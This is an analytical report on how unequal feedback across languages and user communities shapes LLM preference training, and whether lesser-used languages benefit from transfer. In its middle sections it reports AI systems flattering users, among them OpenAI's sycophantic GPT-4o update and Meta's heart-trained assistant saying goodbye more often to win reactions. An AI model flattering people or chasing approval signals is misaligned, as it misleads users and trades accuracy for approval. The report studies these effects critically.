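Claude use is spreading to more kinds of work in many countries. Concentration of use across occupations fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. Fan and Nguyen found that concentration was more likely to fall where English is an official language. They suggest that models have more information about the institutions of these countries because English dominates the training data. Their finding concerns the range of occupations that use Claude rather than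 the number of people who use it, so it does not confirm that language reduces adoption.

### From users to feedback

When models are trained on user signals, a community's share of reactions matters more than its share of users. Suppose a language community makes up 20% of a product's users. If its members send half as many messages as other people, they supply 11% of the messages. If they also react half as often per message, they supply only 6% of the reactions. The statistics above cover users, visits, conversations or messages, but not reactions by language.

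Reaction rates may differ between richer and poorer countries, because users of Meta's assistant leave hearts mostly on friendly or personal chats. If people in poorer countries use that assistant more for schoolwork and less for leisure, as they did with Copilot, their messages would be less likely to lead to a heart, even when they were just as satisfied.

A shortage of data may nevertheless be easing for medium-sized languages. OpenAI found that, among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since 2023. If a million people each sent 10 messages a month and reacted to one in 1,000, they would leave 10,000 reactions a month, as many as speakers of the large language in the earlier example. At the same rates, 5,000 users would leave only 50, as many as speakers of the small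 language.

Measuring how unequal feedback is would require companies to publish the number of ratings and comparisons in each language and the number of accounts that supplied them. The number of accounts would show whether a few heavy users dominate a language's data. Counts from before and after filtering would show whether companies discard more of some languages than others, and yearly counts would show whether the gaps were closing. OpenAI already identifies each user's main language, so it could probably break down its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by users' main language with little extra work. The smallest languages might still be missing, because companies may withhold small counts to protect privacy. Daepp and Slaughter dropped every country with fewer than 50 users for this reason.

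## How much usage shapes commercial training

A community's share of the feedback affects a model only to the extent that the company uses feedback in training. Meta has described its methods in detail for its general assistant and its social chatbots, and OpenAI explained part of its process after an update to ChatGPT went wrong in 2025. Both companies have experimented with users' reactions as one reward among several and use live tests to help decide which models to release.

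### Training on hearts

To train a model on heart reactions, Han and colleagues collected a million responses from Meta's assistant and the conversations that led to them. They included far more hearts than occur naturally, so that 100,000 of the responses had one. At the usual rate, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. The small language in the earlier example would supply only 50 of them.

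A small model from Meta's Llama family learned from these examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. Its predictions were accurate enough to help choose between models. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average predicted score correlated with the actual change in hearts at 0.95.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the one that scored highest. In all three versions, the score gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, each measured by a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

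| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The highest setting gave hearts only 23% of the total weight but quadrupled the number of goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Han and colleagues considered the version with a weight of 0.1 the better compromise.

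Hearts favour certain uses as well as frequent users. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. A community that uses the assistant mainly for homework or medical questions might therefore gain little from this training and still get a less helpful assistant.

### Traffic samples and paid annotators

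Meta's social chatbots, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, depend less on reactions. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions built from January 2024 onwards, eight of them after the public launch that July. Many of the training conversations come from usage, but paid annotators make most of the judgements about which response is better.

Meta's engineers adjust the mix of conversations from live traffic when they select training data. They allow no character to supply more than 3% of the sample and reserve at least 10% for the first exchange of a conversation. They also monitor the mix of languages, but Nie and colleagues give no numerical limit or target for any language. If 80% of conversations were in English and spread across hundreds of characters, the 3% cap could leave English's share almost unchanged.

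Technical choices can greatly change the sample even when nobody intends to favour a group. Engineers wanted to train on prompts that the model handled badly, so they first chose those with the lowest average reward scores. This made role-play and romantic prompts four times as common as they should have been, because the reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations. The engineers then switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. A similar distortion could affect a language if the reward model scored it unusually high or low, but Nie and colleagues report the effect only by type of use.

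Recent traffic was more useful for training than older traffic. In a live test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, compared with one trained on prompts from earlier versions. This makes it harder for a low-usage group to make up for its small monthly supply of conversations by saving them over several years.

Nie and colleagues tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the person replied within ten minutes. They used these only to help rank candidate responses for the training set, because they found user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. When the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, users often withheld the thumbs-up until they got a final answer. Others gave it at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common.

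The share of positive reactions also varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions well by identifying the type of conversation instead of evaluating the response. Similarly, if one community gives a thumbs-up often and another rarely does, a model can predict reactions well by identifying the user's community, without learning what either community likes.

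Meta's reliance on annotators weakens the link between usage and influence, but the busiest users still supply many of the prompts. Nie and colleagues do not report which countries the annotators came from or which languages they spoke.

### How Meta repaired its Hindi replies

Meta's social chatbots often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and sometimes added unrequested English translations. Part of the cause was the reward model, which favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, so training pushed the chat model towards English.

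The engineers built new training data from examples of the failure in live traffic and gathered extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a test set of difficult prompts, wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

A broader measure improved less. The table shows how often the chatbot's language matched the user's in three successive versions from early 2025.

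| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 62% | 83% | 86% |
| Hindi written in Latin letters | 45% | 90% | 87% |
| Spanish | 58% | 92% | 98% |

Some of the remaining mismatches may be legitimate, since a Hindi speaker might ask for help with an English letter. But the gap between Spanish and Hindi suggests the repair was less complete than it appeared on the hard test set. These are also the earliest match rates Nie and colleagues report, and the product had launched more than five months earlier.

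The preference model learns from annotators rather than from counts of users' reactions, so the Hindi failure shows that paid annotation can also disadvantage a language. The annotations may have included too few Hindi examples, although Nie and colleagues do not give the cause. Deliberate data collection then largely fixed the problem.

Engineers would not need much data to notice such a failure in a smaller language. If 38% of replies were in the wrong language, as with Hindi in January, a sample of 50 conversations would contain about 19 of them. The 95% confidence interval would be wide, from roughly 25% to 51%, but even the low end would clearly show a problem. The language with 50,000 messages a month would also supply thousands of failures to learn from, but there might be no engineer checking its results separately. Hindi and Spanish, the only languages for which Nie and colleagues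 report match rates, each have hundreds of millions of speakers.

Wrong-language replies are also among the easiest failures to fix. For any language that software can identify, a program can find the mismatches and label a reply in the user's language as better. If the chatbot replies in the right language but sounds stilted or rude, the company has to find speakers who can judge it. The fixed cost of finding and training them is harder to justify for a small language, so a company could fix the wrong-language replies and leave the stilted or rude ones.

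### What the live tests count

When a company chooses a metric, it also chooses how to weight people. Han and colleagues measured hearts per prompt, which gives each message equal weight. A million prompts produced about 1,000 hearts without heart training and 1,280 at the highest setting. Suppose 900 of the original hearts came from the busy community and 100 from the quiet one. If the busy community's hearts rose by a third and the quiet community's fell by a quarter, the total would still rise by about 28%.

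The measure also makes the results look more certain than they are. Han and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain at roughly 0.7% to 19%, but they treated every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user may leave dozens of hearts. The smaller gain amounts to about 97 extra hearts, so a few such users could account for much of it.

Nie and colleagues' breadth metric comes closer to person weighting, because someone who goes from one active day in the week to two adds as much as someone who goes from five to six. Their depth metric counts only active people, so it can rise when dissatisfied users leave. If every member of the quiet community stopped using the chatbot, average messages per active person would rise from 50 to 90. Breadth would fall, because the people who left would still be counted as inactive.

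The choice of metric affected which of Meta's updates looked best. The January 2025 version raised depth by 19.4% but breadth by only 2.1%, while the next version, in February, raised depth by 11.2% and breadth by 8.8%.

Both metrics can hide a loss to a small group because they average its results with everyone else's. Suppose that speakers of one language make up 1% of users, are as active as everyone else, and use the chatbot 20% less after an update. Overall breadth would fall by 0.2%. The margin of error for the March 2025 version was about ±0.5 percentage points, so the test would probably miss the loss. Even with person weighting, the company would need to break down its results by language to detect such losses reliably.

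### When user feedback misled OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In explaining what went wrong, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a reward can weaken the existing ones, even if they don't change, by reducing their share of the total weight. In Meta's experiment, giving hearts a weight of 0.3 reduced the share of the annotator-trained rewards from 100% to 77%.

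User feedback also influenced the decision to launch. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but people in the live test seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to block future launches over behavioural problems even when live tests looked good, which would reduce the influence of usage. It also planned an optional early testing phase, but few light users will probably volunteer.

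OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight the ratings had or how long it had used them. The later account describes the thumbs-based reward as an addition in the April update, but OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In that first statement, OpenAI also admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

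Ratings may have been a small part of the feedback. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two responses, shown side by side in ChatGPT millions of times a day. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has about 233,000 comparisons, so ChatGPT could collect many times as many in a day. If ChatGPT offered these choices on a fixed share of messages, a busy member would make nine for every one that a quiet member made.

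According to the same report, people liked the model, but early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. A community that wanted more accurate answers may have gained less than one that wanted a pleasant companion.

A group can also gain influence by complaining publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of devoted GPT-4o users begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the model available. OpenAI said that when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it considered feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It then let people choose a friendlier style and adjust how warm the chatbot sounded. The number of messages alone does not explain this customization for a minority, but the people who asked for it already used the product and knew how to attract the company's attention.

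### Whose conversations companies may use

Most major chatbots are trained on consumer conversations unless users opt out, so privacy settings determine whose conversations can be used. On ChatGPT, even paying Plus and Pro subscribers share their data by default, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI excludes business customers from training, along with users of its education products and its versions for healthcare and for teachers, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

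These exclusions can change the balance between communities. If half of the busy community's messages came from business accounts, the company could train on 45,000 of that community's messages and all 10,000 from the quiet community. The quiet community's share would rise from 10% to 18%, and pooled support for brevity would fall from 65% to 61%. By default, students with free ChatGPT accounts supply training data, but students whose universities pay for the education version do not. If institutions in rich countries buy more of these subscriptions, the exclusions shift some influence towards poorer countries.

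The effect of opt-outs on training data depends on who uses them. People who know about the setting and can read the instructions may be more likely to opt out, which would again reduce the share of data from well-informed users. But a community that distrusts foreign technology companies might also opt out in large numbers and lose what little influence it had. OpenAI could settle this, since it records who has turned the setting off.

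A company may not train on every conversation it has permission to use. Meta's engineers filter conversations for privacy and safety and keep only part of what remains. The policies therefore limit who can influence the model, and the company's sampling rules determine how much influence each of those people has.

### Learning from what users write next

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, researchers from Meta and Johns Hopkins University used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. They found that users tried to improve an earlier response in 26.5% of messages, by adding detail or pointing out a problem, and expressed praise in only 1.25%.

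This could greatly ease the shortage of data for a small language. At WildChat's rate, 50,000 messages would contain about 13,000 attempts to correct or refine an answer, whereas at the rate Meta reports they would yield 50 hearts. But the busy community would still supply nine times as much feedback as the quiet one, and so would still outvote it.

Different signals may also give different pictures of what people want. When researchers summarized the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% appeared to prefer serious, formal responses and 4.9% casual, friendly ones. Training on heart reactions, however, had made Meta's assistant more cheerful. The two products attract different users, so the contrast does not prove either signal wrong, but it shows how much the result can depend on which behaviour a company measures.

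The feedback in user messages is noisy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated every user turn after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language model asked to find the feedback automatically identified only 36% of it. Praise was also a doubtful sign of quality. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people thanked the model for answering requests it should have refused.

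Liu and colleagues tested whether user complaints could improve two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers for the small models to copy, some for randomly chosen conversations and some for conversations in which the user had complained. In another version, GPT-4o-mini also read the complaint before answering. The table shows the scores with WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. Higher is better.

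| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, using the complaint worked best on short questions and worst on complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. A simpler method, which encouraged responses that drew praise and discouraged those that drew complaints, had mixed results and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

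Filtering made a much larger difference in the study by Meta and Johns Hopkins. The researchers rewrote unsatisfactory answers using the follow-up message and trained a Llama model to prefer the rewrites. The training raised the model's score in a simulated user evaluation by 2.5 points without filtering and 23.4 points with it. One filter discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer.

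Such a filter could discard feedback from the users who most need to be heard. For example, a Hindi speaker might ask the model to rewrite an English answer in Hindi. A reward model with the bias that Meta found in its social chatbots might score the English answer higher, and the filter would then discard the correction. The researchers gave their reward model a summary of each user's preferences, which might prevent this, but they kept only users with enough conversation history to summarize.

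Their results are also somewhat encouraging for low-usage groups, because training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. A company therefore has a practical reason to limit how much data it takes from each heavy user, even if it doesn't care about fairness. The experiment did not test whether adding a different language or community would help.

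Both studies used public collections of chats, so they show what companies could do with follow-up messages, not how much commercial models already depend on them.

### What companies have not disclosed

Published accounts show that usage affects training, but they do not show that users' influence is proportional to the number of messages they send. At Meta, sampling rules, paid annotators and fixes for Hindi all kept influence from simply following message counts. OpenAI's update is the clearest case of users' approval outweighing other evidence, and the company reversed it within days.

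How much usage matters depends heavily on weights that companies rarely publish. In the opening example, suppose that a reward model trained on a representative panel reproduces the 45% support for brevity, while one trained on usage reproduces the 65%. The first model would score long answers 0.20 points higher, and the second would score brief answers 0.62 points higher. If a company takes a weighted average of the two scores, brief answers win once usage has more than about 24% of the weight. The highest setting in Meta's heart experiment was 23%, just below that. An outsider who knew only that the company "also considers user feedback" could not tell which answer the model would learn to give.

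Han and colleagues published the weights they used, but only for a 2025 experiment, and OpenAI has published none for GPT-4o. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has released each language's share of its filtered training samples or its live test results by language. Meta has not described its annotators' languages in enough detail to show whose judgements replace those of users. Without this information, researchers cannot calculate how much influence a low-usage group has, even if they know how many messages it sends.

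The accounts also describe models from 2024 and 2025. After seeing the side effects, OpenAI and Meta may since have relied less on user reactions or found better ways to learn from them. A company could clarify this without revealing trade secrets. For each major language, it could publish what share of the training feedback came from users rather than annotators, and whether its latest update made speakers of that language more or less likely to keep using the product.

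## Whether small groups benefit from what models learn from large ones

Unequal usage does less harm if what a model learns from large groups also helps small ones. Transfer is an improvement for one group that comes from training on another group's data. It can improve the model's competence, so that it answers correctly and fluently in the group's language, and it can bring the model's answers closer to the group's preferences.

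The knowledge and skills a model learns from a large group can help a small one, even when the two groups prefer different kinds of answers. The right dose of a medicine is the same in English and Swahili, so a model that learns it from English speakers can help Swahili speakers too. But how long, blunt or formal the answer should be depends on the reader.

The opening example shows how one kind of transfer can hide the absence of the other. Suppose that training on the busy community's feedback makes answers both more accurate and shorter, and that the added accuracy is worth 2 points to quiet members. Quiet members prefer long answers by 1.39 points, so the new answers still beat the old ones by 0.61 points, and quiet members choose them 65% of the time. A company that compared the new model only with the old one would correctly conclude that the quiet community had benefited, but it would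 miss that quiet members would choose a long answer over an equally accurate short one 80% of the time.

### How well models work in different languages

The best models now do almost as well on tests of knowledge in some African languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test available in 42 languages, as percentages of its English score. An older version gives similar figures for earlier models. Fable and Opus are large models, and Haiku is a small, cheap one.

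| Language | Opus 4 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 96.3% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

The two sets of figures come from different versions of the test, so they show the direction of change better than its size. Anthropic also ran the newer models at maximum reasoning effort, which many everyday conversations will not use. The remaining gap in Yoruba is much larger for Haiku than for Fable, so speakers who use a cheap or free product may not get the quality that the best score suggests.

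A multiple-choice test requires a model to understand Yoruba but not to write it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested both skills by having models translate English sentences into another language and back. Three AI judges scored how much of the original meaning survived on a scale of 1 to 5, later rescaled to 0 to 1. Their average score agreed well with that of three professional linguists on a sample of 300 translations, including those that had passed through low-resource languages.

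Across 53 models, the average score on the harder sentences was 0.88 for German but 0.29 for Fijian and 0.30 for Quechua. A score of 0.29 is about 2.2 on the judges' original scale, where 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is narrowing. Between the oldest models in the test, from 2024, and the newest, from June 2026, the average score for ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap fell from 0.49 to 0.34. High-resource languages had little room to improve, but the low-resource gain is still large, and the best recent models reach about 0.74 on low-resource languages. These figures compare different models, few of them from before 2025, so the starting point is uncertain.

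*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a similar pattern when it translated texts through sequences of several languages. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, averaged 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource sequences and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource sequences.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, gives a bleaker figure, an average accuracy gap of about 45 percentage points between English or French and 16 African languages on tasks that include mathematics and general knowledge. The average covers many models, probably including older or weaker ones. Haiku 3.5 scored less than half as well in Yoruba as in English, whereas Fable 5.2 scored 1.5% lower. The 45-point figure is therefore a poor guide to the best current models, though it may describe some products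 that people still use.

Another World Bank analysis that month, *How well does AI speak your language?*, compares the number of web addresses in each language with its number of speakers. It shows that many widely spoken languages have little online text, but it does not test any models. It also says that models often lack accuracy in these languages. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) makes the same claim, citing a 2024 paper.

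Average scores for a whole language can also hide failures within it. The World Bank describes a study in which researchers replaced one key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent, and one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%. Someone who writes in Egyptian Arabic may therefore get worse answers than the model's overall score for Arabic implies.

### How much of the competence comes from other languages

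Companies may also have found more Yoruba text, so better scores in Yoruba do not prove that Yoruba speakers benefited from English data. Burkert and colleagues found that the amount of text in a language still makes a large difference, which it would not if competence transferred completely. The correlation between a language's translation score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was 0.86.

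Maltese is an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl among the 29 languages tested. Burkert and colleagues suggest that official translations helped, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union. A small language can therefore catch up without many chatbot users if an institution produces good text in it.

Models cannot yet learn the smallest languages well enough to work in them directly. *BYOL* (2026), which describes a way to add languages to existing models, puts the minimum at about 5 million words of digital text. Below that, it recommends translating the user's question into a larger language and translating the answer back. This gives speakers access to most of what the model has learned. But a model that receives the question in English will probably answer with the length, tone and assumptions it learned from English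 speakers.

### Preference training that crosses languages

Preference training in some languages can improve a model's performance in others. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model, on preference data in several languages, and the model also improved in languages absent from the data. Training on several languages worked better than training on English alone, and the gains grew with the number of languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites evidence that a reward model trained in one language can guide training in another, and that English and other high-resource languages tend to work best as the source.

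*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) shows how preferences learned in English can transfer to other languages without new human judgements. A model trained by DPO on English preferences answers questions in another language. The method uses the model's own DPO scores to rate each answer, paired with an English version of the question. It turns these scores into preference pairs, trains the model on them and repeats the process. The model improved in the other languages and in English.

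No speaker of the other language judges anything in this process. If English speakers like brief answers, the scores will favour brief answers in Swahili too. The method can teach a model to be clear and helpful in Swahili, but it can't teach the model how Swahili speakers' preferences differ from English speakers'.

Most newer experiments have the same limitation because they use translated data. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) took 3,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an English dataset whose preferences came from AI, and used a GPT-5 model to translate them. In every language, the "preferred" response is a translation of the one preferred in English. A model therefore passes the test if it makes the same choice in Korean as in English, even if Koreans would choose differently.

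Preferences learned in one language can transfer weakly to others. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English preferences from three Reddit forums and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Average accuracy across the nine forum-language combinations rose from about 56% before training to 62% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. Reddit votes are hard to predict in any language, so translation does not fully explain the low accuracy.

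### Reward models outside English

A reward model that works badly in a language gives bad guidance to every chat model trained with it. In Meta's Hindi failure, for example, the reward model favoured English replies. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of reward models across languages. It translated about 2,870 English test items into 23 languages, removed bad translations, and measured how often 25 reward models chose the response marked as better.

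Chat models that act as judges did 3% worse on average than in English. Reward models that only output a score, and models trained with DPO, did more than 8% worse, and the worst dropped more than 13%. The table shows the change from English in percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, which is a chat model, for URM Llama 3.1 8B, which only outputs a score, and for the average of the ten best reward models.

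| Type of item | GPT-4 Turbo | URM Llama 3.1 8B | Average of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | −1.6 | −20.8 | −6.2 |
| Difficult chat | −3.6 | −8.0 | −5.6 |
| Safety | −3.2 | −3.4 | −6.0 |
| Reasoning | +0.8 | −6.6 | −2.3 |

The average loss was smallest on reasoning, where one answer is usually right. Reward models changed their choice between languages most often on ordinary chat, where the better answer depends more on taste. Both results are consistent with the idea that competence transfers more easily than preference, though translation may also distort a chatty response more than a calculation.

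Performance fell much more in some languages than in others. Tülu 2 13B, a DPO-trained model, chose the marked response 73.6% of the time in German but 57.5% in Persian, not far above guessing. GPT-4 Turbo varied less, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French.

Reward models have improved since then. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer ones, including one with only 8 billion parameters, outperformed the models that Gureja and colleagues tested. It also found that training made the model worse in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French, when the prompt and the rejected response were in the same language and the preferred response was in another.

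Human preference data are still skewed toward a few languages. *mR3* (2025), which trains reward models for many languages, uses 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models. The votes cover 126 languages, but 52% are in English and 10% are in Polish, with Russian and Chinese the next most common.

M-RewardBench cannot measure whether a reward model reflects what speakers of a language want, because the responses marked as better come from the English test. If it included items from the opening example, with the busy community writing in English and the quiet one in Swahili, it would mark the brief answer as better in both languages. A reward model that had correctly learned the quiet community's taste would then score lower on the Swahili items than one that ignored the community.

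*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a test that comes closer. It covers ten cultures, and reward models must choose between responses that differ in cultural knowledge, values, safety or use of language.

### Why better language skills may not bring cultural fit

Earlier work had suggested that general preference training would not make models globally representative. In 2024, Ryan, Held and Yang studied how this training affects how well a model matches different parts of the world, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that models still favour Western answers after the training. More recently, researchers have asked whether greater skill in a language solves the problem.

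*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared Google's Gemma models and OpenAI models with answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and family in many countries. More capable models matched the survey answers better in Portuguese, but did not consistently do so in some other languages. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of recent work, reaches the same conclusion for values, conversation, emotion and images.

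One reason is that adding a language to the training data may add little about the people who speak it. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that each additional language raised the share of culturally specific material by less than the one before. Translated examples, which are common in datasets for mathematical reasoning, did not raise it at all. By contrast, more than 68% of examples in the Aya dataset, which a large community of contributors created in over 60 languages, were culturally specific.

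Native speakers' judgements can supply some of what is missing. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, such as how to behave as a guest. Native speakers rated about 31,700 responses from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then used DPO to train four small models on the highest-rated and lowest-rated response to each question.

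Training on native speakers' preferences raised Gemma 2 9B's average score from 6.49 to 6.89 on Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic ones and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese ones. These preferences worked better than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large, most of them translated from English. The Arabic training set had only 644 questions, which a company could cover by paying a few speakers.

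Guo and colleagues conclude that models with a stronger grasp of a culture benefit more from this training. Mistral 7B, which started with low scores, barely improved in Chinese or Japanese. But another model rose from 3.78 to 4.88 in Chinese, the largest gain in the experiment, so a low starting score does not always prevent improvement.

*CARE* also offers some of the best evidence that training a model on questions about one culture can improve its answers about another. Adding questions about foreign cultures to training data about the local one raised the score on local questions from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic. The training may have taught the model to take into account where a question comes from, which would help with any culture.

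However, these questions test knowledge of customs as much as taste. When additional speakers rated a sample of the responses, they agreed closely with the original raters, with scores of 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. People disagree far more about everyday requests, even within one country. The original ratings also came from only two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers, too few to show how opinions vary within each culture.

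### Whether groups want different answers

Preferences learned from a large group would suit a small one if both wanted the same kind of answer. The YouGov survey and PRISM suggest that countries differ little on everyday requests and more on contentious subjects.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) tried to separate cultural fit from ordinary quality. Speakers of 14 languages compared morals for five stories. The morals differed in whether they were written for that story or another one, and in whether they came from the reader's own culture. In more than 2,100 comparisons, culture affected readers' choices, but less than the moral's fit with the story did. Readers also consistently preferred morals written by language models to those written by people. This suggests that a model can satisfy people in many countries by doing a task well, at least when the task is short and inoffensive.

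Models already behave differently in different languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes research, published by Anthropic in July 2026, which found that Claude was warm and reassuring in Hindi, more rigorous and challenging in English and Russian, and brief and deferential in Arabic. Speakers of each language may prefer these styles, or the styles may be accidents of Claude's training text. Telling which requires knowing what speakers think of the answers.

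One small experiment directly tested whether a country's preference data make a model share that country's opinions. Researchers selected about 600 preference pairs per country from PRISM participants in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations on neutral subjects. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and compared the copies' answers with each country's answers in GlobalOpinionQA, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

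The researchers calculated each model's own-country advantage by subtracting its average match with the other three countries from its match with its own.

| Training data | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| Britain | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The measure is also misleading, because every model matched American and British opinions at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican ones at 0.70 to 0.72. A model that had learned nothing from Americans would still match them at 0.74 and the other three countries at about 0.72 on average, an apparent advantage of 0.02. Comparing how well different models match the same country's opinions is more informative. The British-trained model matched Chilean opinions better than the Chilean-trained one did, but only by 0.002.

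The training therefore had almost no effect on the models' national opinions, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect that larger models would show. The model had only half a billion parameters, and 600 pairs is a small dataset. Nearly all PRISM conversations are in English, so the Chilean and Mexican participants were not typical of their countries. There were also fewer survey questions for Chile and Mexico. Above all, a person's preference for one holiday recommendation over another may be unrelated to their views on religion or the economy.

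Training on the relevant questions has a much clearer effect. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) divided people into groups in five ways, including by politics, and used DPO to train four models for particular groups, with the same amount of data for each group. On new questions, the trained models gave their own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, compared with 28.0% for models trained for other groups. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and division, and largest for politics.

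Every group's match improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in all five divisions. Results differed between groups even with equal amounts of data, so a company that collected as many judgements from the quiet community as from the busy one might still serve the quiet one less well.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. Preference data can teach a model what a group thinks, but mainly about the kinds of question the data cover. A company that wants to know how a community wants medical advice to be given should collect judgements about medical advice, because it cannot infer them from reactions to casual chat.

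### A test of three models

A direct test would ask speakers of a low-usage language to compare answers from three versions of the same model. Engineers would train the first on everyone's pooled preference data, customize the second with deployment data from speakers of the language, and customize the third with judgements from people recruited to represent those speakers. Raters would see the answers in random order without knowing which version wrote each one.

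The outcome would distinguish between the main views of the problem. If raters liked the pooled model as much as the customized ones, transfer from larger groups would be enough. If they preferred both customized models to the pooled one by the same margin, the community's preferences would differ from those of larger groups, but usage would be an adequate guide to them. If they liked the model based on recruited judgements best, the company would be getting too little information from usage, or getting it from the wrong people. Comparing raters who often use chatbots with raters who rarely do would help show which of the two it was.

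Speakers should write the questions themselves, because translated questions leave out much that is particular to a community. They should also rate accuracy, fluency and tone separately. Otherwise they could prefer a more accurate model overall even if its style suited them less, as in the example of long and brief answers.

AI judges could not replace the raters. Burkert and colleagues tested models on sentences that linguists had chosen for their difficulty. Half of the sentences contained grammatical errors, and on average the models caught only 45% of the errors. The better models did well on ordinary errors, but a speaker of the language would still notice mistakes that a model accepts.

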